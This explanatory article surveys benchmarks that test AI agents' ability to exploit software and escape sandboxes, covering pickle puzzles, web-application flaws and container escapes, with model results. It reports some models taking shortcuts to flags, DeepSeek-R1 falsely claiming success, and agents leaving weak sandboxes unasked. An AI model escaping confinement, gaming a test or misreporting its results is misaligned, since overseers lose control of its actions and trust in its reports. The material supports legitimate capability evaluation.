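# Sandbox escape and code-execution exploits as tests of AI agents' cyber capability

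## What an exploit task is and the terms it uses

An exploit task tests an AI agent's hacking ability. A tester sets up a program with a flaw or an isolation boundary with a gap, and the agent tries to run code or read a file that should be out of its reach. An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it issues a command to a computer, reads the result and chooses the next command. The harness is the software around the model that gives the model tools and instructions and enforces the limits of the test. Tasks range in difficulty from puzzles that a good human team solves in a couple of minutes to exploiting real flaws in web browsers and in operating-system kernels, the core software that controls a machine's hardware and keeps programs apart.

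### From a flaw to running code

A photo-printing website might run a small program on its server that shrinks each picture customers upload to a thumbnail. Each picture file begins with the picture's dimensions. The program reads these, reserves that much memory and copies the picture in, but its author forgot to check that the dimensions are correct. If the picture is larger than stated, the copy runs past the end of the reserved memory and overwrites whatever the program keeps next to it.

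The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or configuration that could let someone do what they should not be able to do. Many of the definitions in *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe a weakness that could be "exploited or triggered". Exploit testing depends on the difference between triggering a weakness and exploiting it.

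A picture that makes the thumbnail program crash is a triggering input (papers say PoC or PoV, for proof of concept or proof of vulnerability). It proves that the flaw is real and that an outsider can reach it, but the program restarts and the sender has gained nothing. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that most earlier benchmarks stopped at the triggering input, which does not show that an attacker could cause harm.

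To get further, the attacker has to control the spill. They might choose which part of memory the program overwrites, or make the program reveal memory that should stay private. Each of these reusable, partial capabilities is called a primitive. An exploit combines primitives to achieve a concrete gain. Testers most often look for code execution, in which the server runs the attacker's instructions with the thumbnail program's permissions. Defences, which papers call mitigations, make this harder. For example, modern systems randomise the addresses at which a program keeps its data, so an attacker who can write to memory may still not know where to write.

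Some exploits do not corrupt memory. Unsafe deserialisation, for example, is a flaw in which a program that rebuilds stored objects from an untrusted file may run code hidden in that file.

### Four abilities that come apart

To attack the photo site, an attacker has to find the missing check, build a picture that crashes the program, turn the crash into code execution, and then use the access gained, perhaps to copy other customers' photographs or reach the payment system. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, a survey of cybersecurity benchmarks, divides outcomes into four levels that match these steps.

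Finding a flaw takes much more work than triggering a known one. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that human experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. Automated tools that feed programs random inputs take a median of 324 days to expose flaws in the open-source projects they monitor. The two figures measure different things, but they give a rough sense of how much easier a task becomes when the tester tells the agent where to look.

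AI models have differed most in whether they can go from triggering a flaw to exploiting it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave agents 41 already patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Eight publicly available models reached the flawed code in nearly every case and often crashed the engine. Only one of the eight achieved code execution, on a single flaw and only inside its maker's own harness. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model not on general release, achieved it on 18 flaws.

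Skill at using access does not follow from skill at exploitation either. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint test of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, by the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI. The model achieved code execution on none of the 41 V8 flaws. In a simulated company network, where it started with initial access, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack, and all 32 in one attempt out of ten. Part of the contrast comes from the targets, because the network had no defenders and a deliberately planted route through it, while V8 is among the best-protected software, but the V8 result alone would still have understated what the model could do.

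### Several boundaries called "sandbox"

A sandbox is a boundary meant to confine code. NIST's *Sandbox* applies the term to an application with most of its permissions removed, a controlled environment for software that may be malicious, and the separation of several operating systems on one machine. Four very different kinds of sandbox matter for exploit tasks.

The simplest sandbox is a restricted interpreter, a program that runs code in a language such as Python but blocks certain operations, such as opening files. Escaping it means getting it to run a blocked operation.

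Inside a browser engine, the sandbox is a region of memory. V8's developers designed theirs to stop memory errors in the engine from spreading to the rest of the browser process, and they compare it to the separation between ordinary programs and the kernel. In their documentation, they assume that an attacker can already change anything inside the region, so getting out takes a further vulnerability. Escaping gives the attacker control of roughly one browser tab, which Chrome encloses in another sandbox. *Sandboxing V8*, a slide deck by the Google engineer Groß, lists what a full attack needs: a V8 vulnerability, an escape from the V8 sandbox, and an escape from the Chrome sandbox.

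Containers and virtual machines confine whole working environments. A draft guide from NIST describes containers as "a form of operating system virtualization". Each container has its own files and processes, but all of them share the host machine's kernel. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer and runs its own kernel, and a layer of software called the hypervisor keeps it apart from the host. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) relies on this difference for safety, running each container inside a virtual machine so that an agent that breaks out of the container is still confined. Attacks on the hypervisor are out of scope. The paper also excludes application flaws, such as unsafe deserialisation, because they don't show how well a container isolates its contents.

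A report that a model "escaped its sandbox" thus means little unless the reader knows which sandbox it was. An agent may get out of a container because someone misconfigured it. Getting out of the V8 region requires close reasoning about how a running program arranges its memory, so escaping a misconfigured container is weak evidence that an agent can do it.

### The parts of a task

Suppose a tester builds a task around the thumbnail program. The target is a server running the flawed version. The agent's starting access is the same as any customer's, so it can upload pictures and view thumbnails. The information it gets is the program's source code, two sentences about the missing check, and one picture that causes a crash. Its tools are a command line on a separate machine, a debugger for watching programs as they run, and a private copy of the thumbnail program to practise on. The limit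 on effort is 200 turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and one command. The tester has put a flag, a secret string generated afresh for every run, in a file on the server that no customer can open. When the agent believes it has found the flag, it submits it. The checker, a short program on a machine the agent cannot touch, compares the submission with the real flag and awards one point if they match and none if they don't.

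Published tasks have the same parts, with a good deal of variation in each.

Targets can stop working as the software around them changes. Shao, Jancheska and colleagues (2024) validated 200 of 568 old competition puzzles for *NYU CTF Bench*, and some of those 200 ran only with outdated software packages. Many testers also write a reference solution. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) includes a solution script for each task to prove that it could be solved. Without one, a failure may mean only that the flaw was never exploitable, a limitation that Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their *ExploitGym* tasks.

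The access an agent starts with depends on the attack the tester has in mind. Marchand and colleagues give the agent a command line inside the container it has to escape, because companies that deploy agents normally grant them this access. The agent therefore starts with code execution inside the container, and the test is whether it can get out.

One flaw can yield several tasks, depending on how much information the agent receives. In *CyberGym*, Wang and colleagues define four levels. At the lowest, the agent receives only the source code. The second level adds a description of the flaw, the third a record of where the program crashes, and the fourth the patch that fixed it. The levels loosely track the difference between a zero-day, which is a flaw the software's maintainers have not discovered, and an N-day, which is one they have published or patched. A patch helps attackers because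 it points to the faulty code while many machines still run the old version. *AgentXploit* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on AI agent software, has separate modes for analysing code, exploiting a vulnerability named in advance, and doing both from start to finish.

Nearly all exploit tasks give the agent a command line. Lee and Brumley give every model the same six tools, so that differences in score come from the model. Tasks may limit effort by turns, hours, or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Lee and Brumley chose a limit of 300 turns because a time limit penalises models whose provider responds slowly.

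Some tasks accept proof other than a flag. *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes CVE-Bench, a benchmark of web applications that accepts any of eight kinds of damage as proof, including altered database records and an unauthorised administrator login. When the agent has to produce a triggering input, the checker (an "oracle" or "verifier" in many papers) usually compares the program's behaviour before and after the patch. In *CyberGym*, it runs the input on both versions and counts a success only if the old version crashes and the new one does not. This rules out inputs that crash the program for reasons unrelated to the patched bug.

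A pass-or-fail checker doesn't measure partial progress. An agent that never understands the missing check in the thumbnail program scores zero, and so does one that gains control over the server's memory but runs out of turns just before reaching the flag.

### Why laboratories and governments use these tasks

UK AISI and CAISI call code execution the highest-severity outcome in exploit development, because it lets an attacker take over the target. It is also easy to confirm. A program can check thousands of submitted strings against a flag without human judgment, whereas an expert would have to read and judge a written security analysis.

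AI companies also need evidence for commitments they have made. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has compiled the cyber thresholds at which its member firms promise closer scrutiny or stronger safeguards, and nearly every firm treats the discovery of unknown flaws as a major marker. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, includes automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. The Forum cautions that a single evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, but the tests can still affect a release. According to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits was a main reason Anthropic limited access to it, and no public exploit benchmark at the time was hard enough to measure that skill properly.

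Governments run their own tests as well as public ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a British suite of 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering skills that include vulnerability research and exploitation. Defenders can use the results too, since a maintainer with a long list of reported flaws can use working exploits to decide which ones to fix first.

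### From puzzles to complete exploits

The format comes from human competitions. Shao and colleagues trace capture-the-flag (CTF) contests, in which teams solve security puzzles to obtain flags, to the DEF CON hacker conference in 1993. They describe their own benchmark as a successor to the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, where the US military research agency DARPA had machines find and patch flaws unaided. Their 200 puzzles and the 40 professional-level ones in *Cybench* established the format for testing AI in 2024, when the best models solved only those *Cybench* puzzles that the fastest human team had solved within 11 minutes. Puzzles are tidier than real software, so researchers turned to flaws from actual projects. *CyberGym* has 1,507 of these flaws, and an agent succeeds by reproducing a crash. The best agents in the original experiments succeeded about 20% of the time, and Mythos Preview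 later scored 83.1% in Anthropic's tests, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A test nears saturation when the best models score too high for it to distinguish them, and Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to last for years now saturate within months. In May 2026 *ExploitBench* and *ExploitGym* required a complete exploit against real software rather than just a crash, and in late June the testing company Irregular released a benchmark that also covers gaining higher privileges and reaching a restricted network.

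## Puzzle tasks: unsafe deserialisation and restricted interpreters

The smallest exploit tasks are competition puzzles, which may consist of a couple of short files and a single flaw. Unsafe deserialisation and gaps in restricted interpreters suit this format well, and neither requires the attacker to corrupt memory.

### How loading data can run code

Suppose the photo-printing site also lets customers design albums. The server holds each album in memory as a set of linked objects (pages, pictures and captions). To save the album, the program turns these objects into a string of bytes, which is called serialisation. Deserialisation rebuilds the objects from the bytes. If the site lets customers download the saved album as a file and upload it later, the program rebuilds objects from a file that anyone could have edited.

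The danger depends on the file's format. A file in a plain data format such as JSON holds only text, numbers, lists and similar values, so editing it can change the album's details but cannot make the server run code. A file in Python's built-in pickle format stores instructions for recreating the data, and Python executes them when it loads the file, as Mao (2021) explains in *ångstromCTF 2021*, a write-up of three competition puzzles.

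Pickle has instructions because Python cannot recreate some objects just by copying values. Python has to call a function to make them, so a pickle can name a function and supply its inputs. The loader cannot distinguish a function that builds an album page from one that starts another program on the server. It also calls the function before the site's own code receives the result, so checking afterwards that the object is an album is too late.

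Developers still use pickle widely. *We May Have Finally Fixed Python's 25-Year-Old Vulnerability*, by iyehuda, mentions its use by Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and by Python's own system for dividing work between processes. The article proposes a change to Python that would block exploits while a pickle is loading. Developers can already write a restricted loader, which lets a pickle use only certain functions. Since a pickle is in effect a program in a very small language, a restricted loader is a kind of restricted interpreter, and it tends to fail for the same reasons.

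### Why restricted interpreters leak

A website that teaches Python might run its students' exercises in a restricted interpreter. The interpreter would probably block code from opening files, starting other programs or loading extra modules, which are ready-made collections of functions.

The designer can enforce these rules in several ways, each with its own weakness. A text filter rejects code that contains banned words or characters, but a programming language usually offers more than one way to write the same operation. Removing the names of dangerous functions stops the submitted code from calling them directly, but the functions stay in memory, and the code may still reach them by following links between Python objects. A list of approved items is stricter than either method, but an approved module may have loaded something powerful for its own use, and code that can reach the module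 may be able to reach that too.

The designer has to close every such path, while an attacker needs to find only one.

### Turning a flaw into a task

To turn the album feature into a puzzle, a tester would cut it down to a small service that accepts a saved album and rebuilds it with pickle, which is the planted flaw. A restricted loader blocks the obvious exploit but has one deliberate gap. The flag goes in a file that the service can read but never displays, so the agent has to make the service run code to get it.

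*Cybench*, by Zhang and colleagues, gives the agent a short description of each task and, for many of them, the service's source code with a dummy flag in place of the real one. The real flag is in a separate container that runs the live service, which the agent can reach only over a network. The agent can therefore test an exploit on its own copy, but the exploit has to work on the live service. The maintainers run their reference solutions automatically and check that each server is up, which makes it less likely that a broken service is mistaken for a hard puzzle.

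Since a flag gives no partial credit, Zhang and colleagues also divide each task into subtasks, which are short-answer questions that lead up to the flag. In their experiments, the agent had five turns and one answer for each question. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored four out of five on the subtasks of a login puzzle. It found the flag but named the wrong file as the location of the flaw.

Guidance of this kind did not reliably help agents finish tasks. With one attempt per task, GPT-4o obtained the flag on 12.5% of tasks without subtasks and 17.5% with them, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 17.5% to 15%. An agent can learn from a question which file to examine and still have to build a working exploit, which is the hardest part.

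### A worked example: "Were Pickle Phreaks Revenge"

One *Cybench* task, "Were Pickle Phreaks Revenge", combines unsafe deserialisation with a restricted environment. It comes from Cyber Apocalypse 2024, a competition run by the training company Hack The Box, where the fastest team took two hours to solve it.

The agent receives the network address of a running service and its code. The two important Python files contain the service and its sandbox, which limits what a pickle may load. The agent's only instruction is to capture the flag at that address.

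The agent first has to work out what the service does with its input. This is easier than it would be in real software because the puzzle's title suggests pickle deserialisation to anyone who knows Python. The agent then has to read the sandbox code and work out what it permits and rejects. The solution depends on an insecure import, a permitted module that gives access to more than the sandbox should allow. An agent could miss this if it only checks that each rule works as intended, so it also has to consider what a pickle can reach through each permitted item.

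Once the agent has found a path, it writes a pickle that follows it, tests the pickle on its own copy of the service, reads the error message and revises. It then sends the pickle to the live service and submits the flag that comes back. It scores zero unless it submits the real flag, even if it explains the flaw perfectly or its exploit works on the copy.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), a collection of existing security tests, lists the techniques for this task as pickle exploitation, code injection and reverse engineering. The puzzle tests four broader skills. The agent has to read a small amount of unfamiliar code closely and know Python's object model, meaning how objects, types and modules link to one another. It has to work out what a filter fails to cover, which is harder than following what the filter does. It also has to learn from failed attempts and change its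 plan.

Python manages memory addresses itself, so an agent doesn't have to deal with them in these puzzles. A pickle that works on the practice copy will normally work on the live service, and a failed one usually produces a readable error message. To exploit the thumbnail program from the previous section, an agent would have to track which bytes are adjacent in memory and get around the randomised addresses, and a wrong guess might just crash the program. An agent can therefore be good at pickle puzzles and still fail to exploit a memory flaw.

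*Cybench* contains two similar tasks. In "Unbreakable", the service filters a line of Python typed by the user and then runs it, without using pickle. "Just Another Pickle Jail" is a harder pickle puzzle with several layers of restrictions, and the fastest team took about twice as long to solve it as to solve "Were Pickle Phreaks Revenge".

The 2024 models could not solve either pickle task. On "Were Pickle Phreaks Revenge", Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o each answered two of the four subtasks but never got the flag, even with three attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved "Unbreakable", but only with subtasks to guide it and a continuous terminal session instead of separate commands.

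### Cybench scores from 2024 to 2026

The 40 *Cybench* tasks come from four competitions: Cyber Apocalypse, SekaiCTF, GlacierCTF and HKCERT. Zhang and colleagues chose contests from 2022 to 2024 to reduce the chance that models had seen the solutions in training. *Cybench* classifies 16 of the tasks as cryptography and only two as exploitation. It puts both pickle tasks and "Unbreakable" under miscellaneous. A high total score is therefore mainly evidence of broad puzzle-solving ability, and little evidence of skill at memory exploits.

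Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the eight models in the original experiments, solving seven tasks without guidance. GPT-4o solved five, and Llama 3 70B, the weakest, solved two. Zhang and colleagues thought that agents lacked the insights that take experts time to reach. On the hardest task, no model could carry out the exploit even when given the type of attack in the subtasks.

Within two years the test had become too easy for the best models. Anthropic reported near-100% pass rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and called *Cybench* "saturated" (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, *Every Model Cheats*, 2026). In April 2026 it reported 100% for Claude Mythos Preview and judged the benchmark no longer informative about its strongest models.

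Many other models still failed the pickle tasks. Kouremetis and colleagues ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty *Cybench* tasks, giving each model one attempt of up to 30 minutes per task. They discounted any run in which the model tried to look up the solution or find the flag by another shortcut. On that basis, only four of the 22 solved "Were Pickle Phreaks Revenge". When the instructions forbade shortcuts, eight of 21 or seven of 22 solved it, depending on the wording. Only one model solved "Just Another Pickle Jail" under each set of instructions.

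These results are compatible with Anthropic's, because Mythos Preview was not among the 22 models, several of which were small and cheap, and the time limit was tight. The counts are also noisy because they come from single attempts. Still, the results suggest that a puzzle that no longer distinguishes between the best models can still be useful for testing the rest, provided someone checks how each model got the flag.

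### Code execution in real web applications

Web applications test similar skills more realistically. They run on a server, accept input from strangers and often contain flaws that do not involve memory. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) recreates 40 open-source web applications with flaws that the US National Vulnerability Database published within a six-week period in 2024. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Every flaw has a severity score of at least 9 out of 10. The targets include online shops, mail servers, AI tools and plugins for the website builder WordPress.

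In the "one-day" setting, the agent receives the published description of the flaw, while in the "zero-day" setting it has to find a weakness itself. It usually starts with just the application's address and the list of eight accepted kinds of damage. A checker alongside the application looks for signs of each kind, such as a site that no longer responds, a changed database table, or a change in the administrator's last login time.

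The checker tests for damage, regardless of which flaw caused it. In one case, the agent had a description of a flaw in a payroll system but found an easier one in the login form and got in as administrator. This reasonably counted as a success, since a real attacker would also take the easier route. However, a success doesn't prove that the agent could exploit the flaw in the catalogue.

Early scores were low. With GPT-4o and five attempts per task, the best agents exploited 13% of the flaws in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting, according to the paper's results section. (The introduction gives 13% for the one-day setting.) The agent software built for *Cybench* exploited only 2.5% even with a description. Zhu and colleagues explain that it was designed for tasks with a clear target, whereas an agent must explore a web application extensively to find what to attack. The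 other agents used the same model, so the gap came from the agent software, and software that suits puzzles may be a poor fit for real applications.

The original eight outcomes did not include code execution. One of them, arbitrary file upload, involved creating a file where users should not be able to write. Version 2.1.0, which Steel.dev's *CVE-Bench* dates to January 2026, replaced it with remote code execution. This is a stricter requirement because an attacker who can place a file on a server cannot necessarily get the server to run it.

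Scores from different versions are therefore hard to compare, and some early scores were probably too high. Kouremetis and colleagues cite a study in which stricter rules for building benchmarks reduced overestimation of performance on *CVE-Bench* by 33%.

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight models, which anyone can download, on version 2.1. With 16 attempts at each task, the models solved between 15% and 20% of the tasks at least once in the zero-day setting, and between 27.5% and 37.5% in the one-day setting. When the agent could rewrite its own prompts and tools after each failure, the best model, the Chinese Kimi K2.5, solved 37.5% in the zero-day setting and 45% in the one-day setting. It still had 16 attempts at each task, so the improvement came from learning between attempts.

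Known flaws have published descriptions, and often published exploits, that may be in a model's training data. BB Arena tries to avoid this by keeping its targets private. Its *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated in November 2026, describes 100 practice targets, or "labs", based on the organisation's own research into web applications and APIs. Agents get no source code and no hints. Each lab has four rungs, from the first break to a completed chain of attacks, and counts as solved only if the agent proves all four. To prove a rung, the lab's checker must detect the action, and the agent's own record must contain a proof specific to that copy of the lab.

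Claude Opus 5 solved the most labs, with 22 after a first attempt and a retry. It proved 178 of the 400 rungs, so it often broke into a target without completing the chain. Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash each solved 21, a difference too small for the order to mean much.

This is a much lower top score than models now reach on *Cybench*, but it calls for some caution. BB Arena left 11 of its 31 model configurations out of the ranking because their safety refusals interrupted too many labs, so the leader may not be the most capable model. The labs also cover web flaws in general, so solving one may not involve code execution. Because the labs are private, outsiders have to rely on BB Arena's account of their difficulty and realism. BB Arena also markets labs for training AI models, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that models still have a lot to learn.

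### How much a solved puzzle proves

Critics say puzzle tasks are too small, hint at the flaw, and have publicly available solutions. All three criticisms apply to "Were Pickle Phreaks Revenge". Its important code fits in two files, its title includes the name of the vulnerable format, and write-ups from its competition are online. The agent also knows from the start that a solution exists, which an attacker facing a real application does not.

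Security experts disagree about how much this matters. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop where experts considered a criminal group trying to develop and deploy malware inside a large company. The experts started from a 25% chance of success without AI. For each of five *Cybench* tasks, they then estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that task but none harder.

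For "Just Another Pickle Jail", three experts settled on 55% to 60%, and two on 33%. One of the three thought that a model able to reason about layered restrictions could do the same in many other systems. The more cautious group argued that real malware development is messy and involves many connected problems, so skill at isolated challenges adds little. "Unbreakable" impressed the experts less. One called it more tedious than creative and noted that much has already been written about escaping restricted Python.

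The percentages are weak evidence, since there were only five usable estimates for the task and the experts had 15 minutes in total to read about it, discuss it and settle on a figure. Their disagreement is more interesting, because they were all judging the same hypothetical success. More puzzles of the same kind would not have resolved it, so Murray and colleagues recommend tests that more closely resemble real attacks.

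Defenders of puzzles can reply that a small task isolates one skill and takes little work to prepare. Competition organisers have already built the puzzles and often explained the solutions, whereas Zhu and colleagues spent 5 to 24 hours on each of their web applications. Failures on puzzles are also easier to interpret. An agent may fail on *CVE-Bench* because it misuses a tool, explores the wrong part of the site or wastes its turns studying the checker, and none of these shows whether it could have exploited the flaw. Failure on a pickle puzzle has fewer possible explanations, and subtasks can narrow them further.

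The reply is more convincing for failures than for successes. An agent that cannot find the gap in a short filter, given the code and plenty of time, is unlikely to find one in a large application. Success shows only that the agent can find a gap when it knows there is one.

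## Container escape tasks

An attacker who solves a pickle puzzle can run code inside one service. A company can limit the damage by running that service in a container, which should keep the attacker from reaching the host, the machine it runs on. In a container escape task, the agent can already run commands inside a container, and the tester checks whether it can reach the host.

### How a container confines a program

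Suppose the photo-printing site moves its thumbnail program into a container. The program now has its own files, network connections, user accounts and list of running processes. The host's kernel provides these separate copies, according to MITRE's *MID-015*, an entry in a catalogue of device protections.

The kernel also restricts what the container may do. It splits the administrator's powers into separate permissions and withholds most of them, and it can refuse whole categories of request. Marchand and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which such restrictions blocked about 68% of attempts to gain higher privileges, while the separate copies and limits on resources alone blocked only about 22%. A developer who loosens the restrictions to get a program working may therefore remove much of the protection without noticing, because the container still looks separate.

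If the thumbnail program ran in a virtual machine instead, an attacker who exploited a flaw in that machine's kernel would control only the virtual machine and would need a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to reach the host. In a container, the same kernel flaw could expose the host and every other container on it. A kernel also usually has a larger attack surface than a hypervisor, which is why MITRE describes containers as the weaker form of isolation. Containers remain popular because they use fewer resources than running a full operating system for each program.

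Container isolation can fail in the orchestration, in the runtime and its configuration, or in the shared kernel.

A large site may run thousands of containers on many machines and manage them with an orchestrator, such as Kubernetes. In *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) explain that an orchestrator fetches packaged applications, chooses a machine for each one and monitors the containers as they run. Anyone who can send commands to the orchestrator has considerable power over those machines. Isolation can fail because a container has an account with too many permissions, or because the orchestrator itself has a flaw.

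A program called the runtime creates and starts the containers on each machine, whether the container system is Docker, the best known, or another. The runtime has high privileges on the host, so a flaw in it can give an attacker those privileges. An attacker may also be able to escape a container when the runtime works as designed, because whoever starts the container chooses its settings. A developer might grant the container nearly all of the administrator's powers, share one of the host's folders with it, or let it send commands to the runtime.

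Getting all these settings right reduces the amount of kernel code that a container can reach, but some code remains reachable and may contain a flaw.

### The design of SandboxEscapeBench

Researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 and updated their paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Four of its 18 tasks concern orchestration, eight concern the runtime and its configuration, and six concern the kernel. Marchand and colleagues looked for different kinds of weaknesses that appear in security advisories and have a published exploit. Eight of the 18 tasks involve only a bad setting or an excessive permission, and the other ten use flaws published between 2016 and 2024, so no task requires the agent to discover an unknown flaw.

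The researchers took their categories from a survey of container security that also covers applications and hardware. They left out application flaws because these depend on which application a company runs. They also left out hardware attacks, such as inferring secrets from tiny differences in a processor's timing, because these require special equipment and conditions that a standard test can't easily reproduce.

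In each task, the container runs inside a virtual machine that serves as its host, and the tester saves the flag in a file on the virtual machine. An agent that escapes the container can therefore read the flag without gaining access to the computer running the test.

In most tasks, the agent has administrator rights inside the container, although these should not extend to the host. It can connect to the host and the internet but has no search tool. The agent learns from the prompt that it is in a container and where the flag is, but not what the weakness is.

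The prompt also describes the work as authorised security testing and tells the agent to escape, so a success shows what the agent can do on request. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) instead tests whether models leave a weak sandbox during routine work without being asked.

Every task has a reference solution script. The researchers also gave these scripts to a model and had it complete the tasks through the normal harness, which confirmed that the harness worked.

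The checker accepts only the exact flag. DeepSeek-R1 submitted an average of 21 wrong flags per run and falsely reported success in 87% of its failures, so its score would have been far higher if testers had relied on its own reports.

AISI also keeps a private set of tasks for its own evaluations. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* gives security and the integrity of the test as reasons for keeping them private.

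### Skills at each layer

In every task, the agent first has to find out which permissions the container has, which parts of the host it can reach, and which versions of the kernel and runtime are in use. It can collect this information with ordinary commands, but picking out the one relevant detail among hundreds is harder.

In the configuration tasks, that detail is usually an over-broad permission. The agent has to recognise that a permission with an unremarkable name gives it a way to reach the host. It then needs only a few more commands in the easiest tasks, but has to write a short program in others.

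One successful run by Claude Opus 4.5 took 47 commands. The model listed the container's permissions, tried some more obvious routes without success, and then identified a permission that could let it read the host's files. Its first program to use that permission failed, but the model worked out why, corrected the program and read the flag. The run tested knowledge of Linux and the ability to learn from an error message, but it did not require memory corruption.

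Tasks based on a runtime flaw require the agent to match a version number to a published vulnerability and then adapt a known exploit. An exploit written for one machine often fails on another because a file is in a different place or a tool is missing. Since the agent has no search tool, it depends heavily on what it remembers from training. Orchestration flaws add the difficulty of understanding how several programs, some outside the container, trust one another.

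The hardest kernel tasks require reasoning about how the kernel manages memory and permissions. The agent may have to build an exploit primitive, use it to gain higher privileges, and then use those privileges to gain access outside the container. A mistake can crash the whole virtual machine.

The layers match these skills only roughly. For example, one of the six kernel tasks involves only a misconfiguration, and Marchand and colleagues place it among the easier ones.

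### The first results

The researchers tested nine models for the original paper, giving each five runs per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per run. They sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels based on how long a security professional would need to complete them.

The six tasks on the two easiest levels are all configuration errors. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 escaped in every run. Smaller models were less consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 always solved three of the six tasks, but succeeded only once in 15 runs on the other three. It was evidently familiar with some common mistakes but could rarely work out the others.

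GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each had a 40% success rate on the seven tasks at the middle level. Both models solved the same three tasks in at least four of five runs and never solved the other four. Two of the three solved tasks involved excessive permissions, and the third involved a kernel flaw published in 2022. The four unsolved tasks involved both runtime flaws and two other kernel flaws. For a company judging its own risk, these task-level results are more useful than the average.

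The original analysis reported no successes on the two hardest levels, but the full results in the updated paper show that Opus 4.5 succeeded in two of five runs on one of the hardest kernel tasks.

Five runs are too few to give a precise success rate for any single task. By the paper's 95% confidence intervals, a model that succeeds in all five runs could have a true success rate as low as 57%, and one that fails all five could have a rate as high as 43%. The results pooled by difficulty level are more reliable, and the gap between the easy and hard tasks is much too large to be due to chance.

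GPT-5.2 had an overall success rate of 27%, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened GPT-5.2's skills as an agent, but they had no access to the training details. The model also stopped early in most of its failed runs, so its score may partly reflect a tendency to quit rather than a lack of skill.

### Mythos Preview and the 2026 update

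Soon after releasing the benchmark, the researchers tested several newer models and raised the limit to 100 million tokens per run. The table gives the share of successful runs at each level for eight of the models. These figures come from the updated paper and differ by a few points from the original ones.

| Model | Token limit | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
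| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
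| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |

Claude Mythos Preview solved every task at least once in five runs (a pass@5 of 100%). Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. Marchand and colleagues compare this with *Cybench*, where the best scores took about 18 months to rise from roughly 10% to 82%.

The improvement was strikingly fast, but the comparison between old and new models is not entirely fair because the newer models had 40 times as many tokens, which may explain some of their advantage. The researchers call the benchmark saturated, which is true if one success in five attempts is enough. Success rates on single attempts still distinguish Mythos Preview from the other models, and it did not solve every task reliably.

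Mythos Preview's weakest results were on the two level 4 tasks, which both involve flaws in orchestration software. It solved one once in five runs and the other twice. No other model solved either. It did much better on the level 5 tasks, two of which involve kernel flaws, so tasks were also hard for reasons other than requiring deep knowledge of the kernel.

### When an agent breaks its own environment

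Mythos Preview failed 14 of its 90 runs. In all 14, it had crashed the environment it was working in and could no longer issue useful commands. Opus 4.6 crashed its environment in 20 of its 31 failed runs, GPT-5.4 Pro in 19 of 30, and GPT-5.5 in 15 of 32.

The researchers found 75 of these cases by looking for runs that ended in an unbroken series of failed commands with signs of a broken system. In 18, the whole virtual machine had stopped responding, typically after an attempt to exploit the kernel. In the other 57, the damage was in the container or the software that managed it.

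Earlier models had not caused such crashes in the original test. Marchand and colleagues think that weaker models rarely got far enough into the dangerous exploits, and that longer runs give an agent more chances to break something. Most crashes nevertheless came early, after a median of 11% of the run. The figure would be somewhat higher if it excluded the useless turns after each crash, when the harness kept prompting the agent.

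A crash counts as a failure because the agent did not obtain the flag. The researchers add that a crash in a real system would attract attention and end the agent's access. Losing access is the more convincing reason, since the test is otherwise set up as if nobody is watching. Reliability is part of the skill because an attacker who gets one chance at a machine needs an exploit that works without crashing it.

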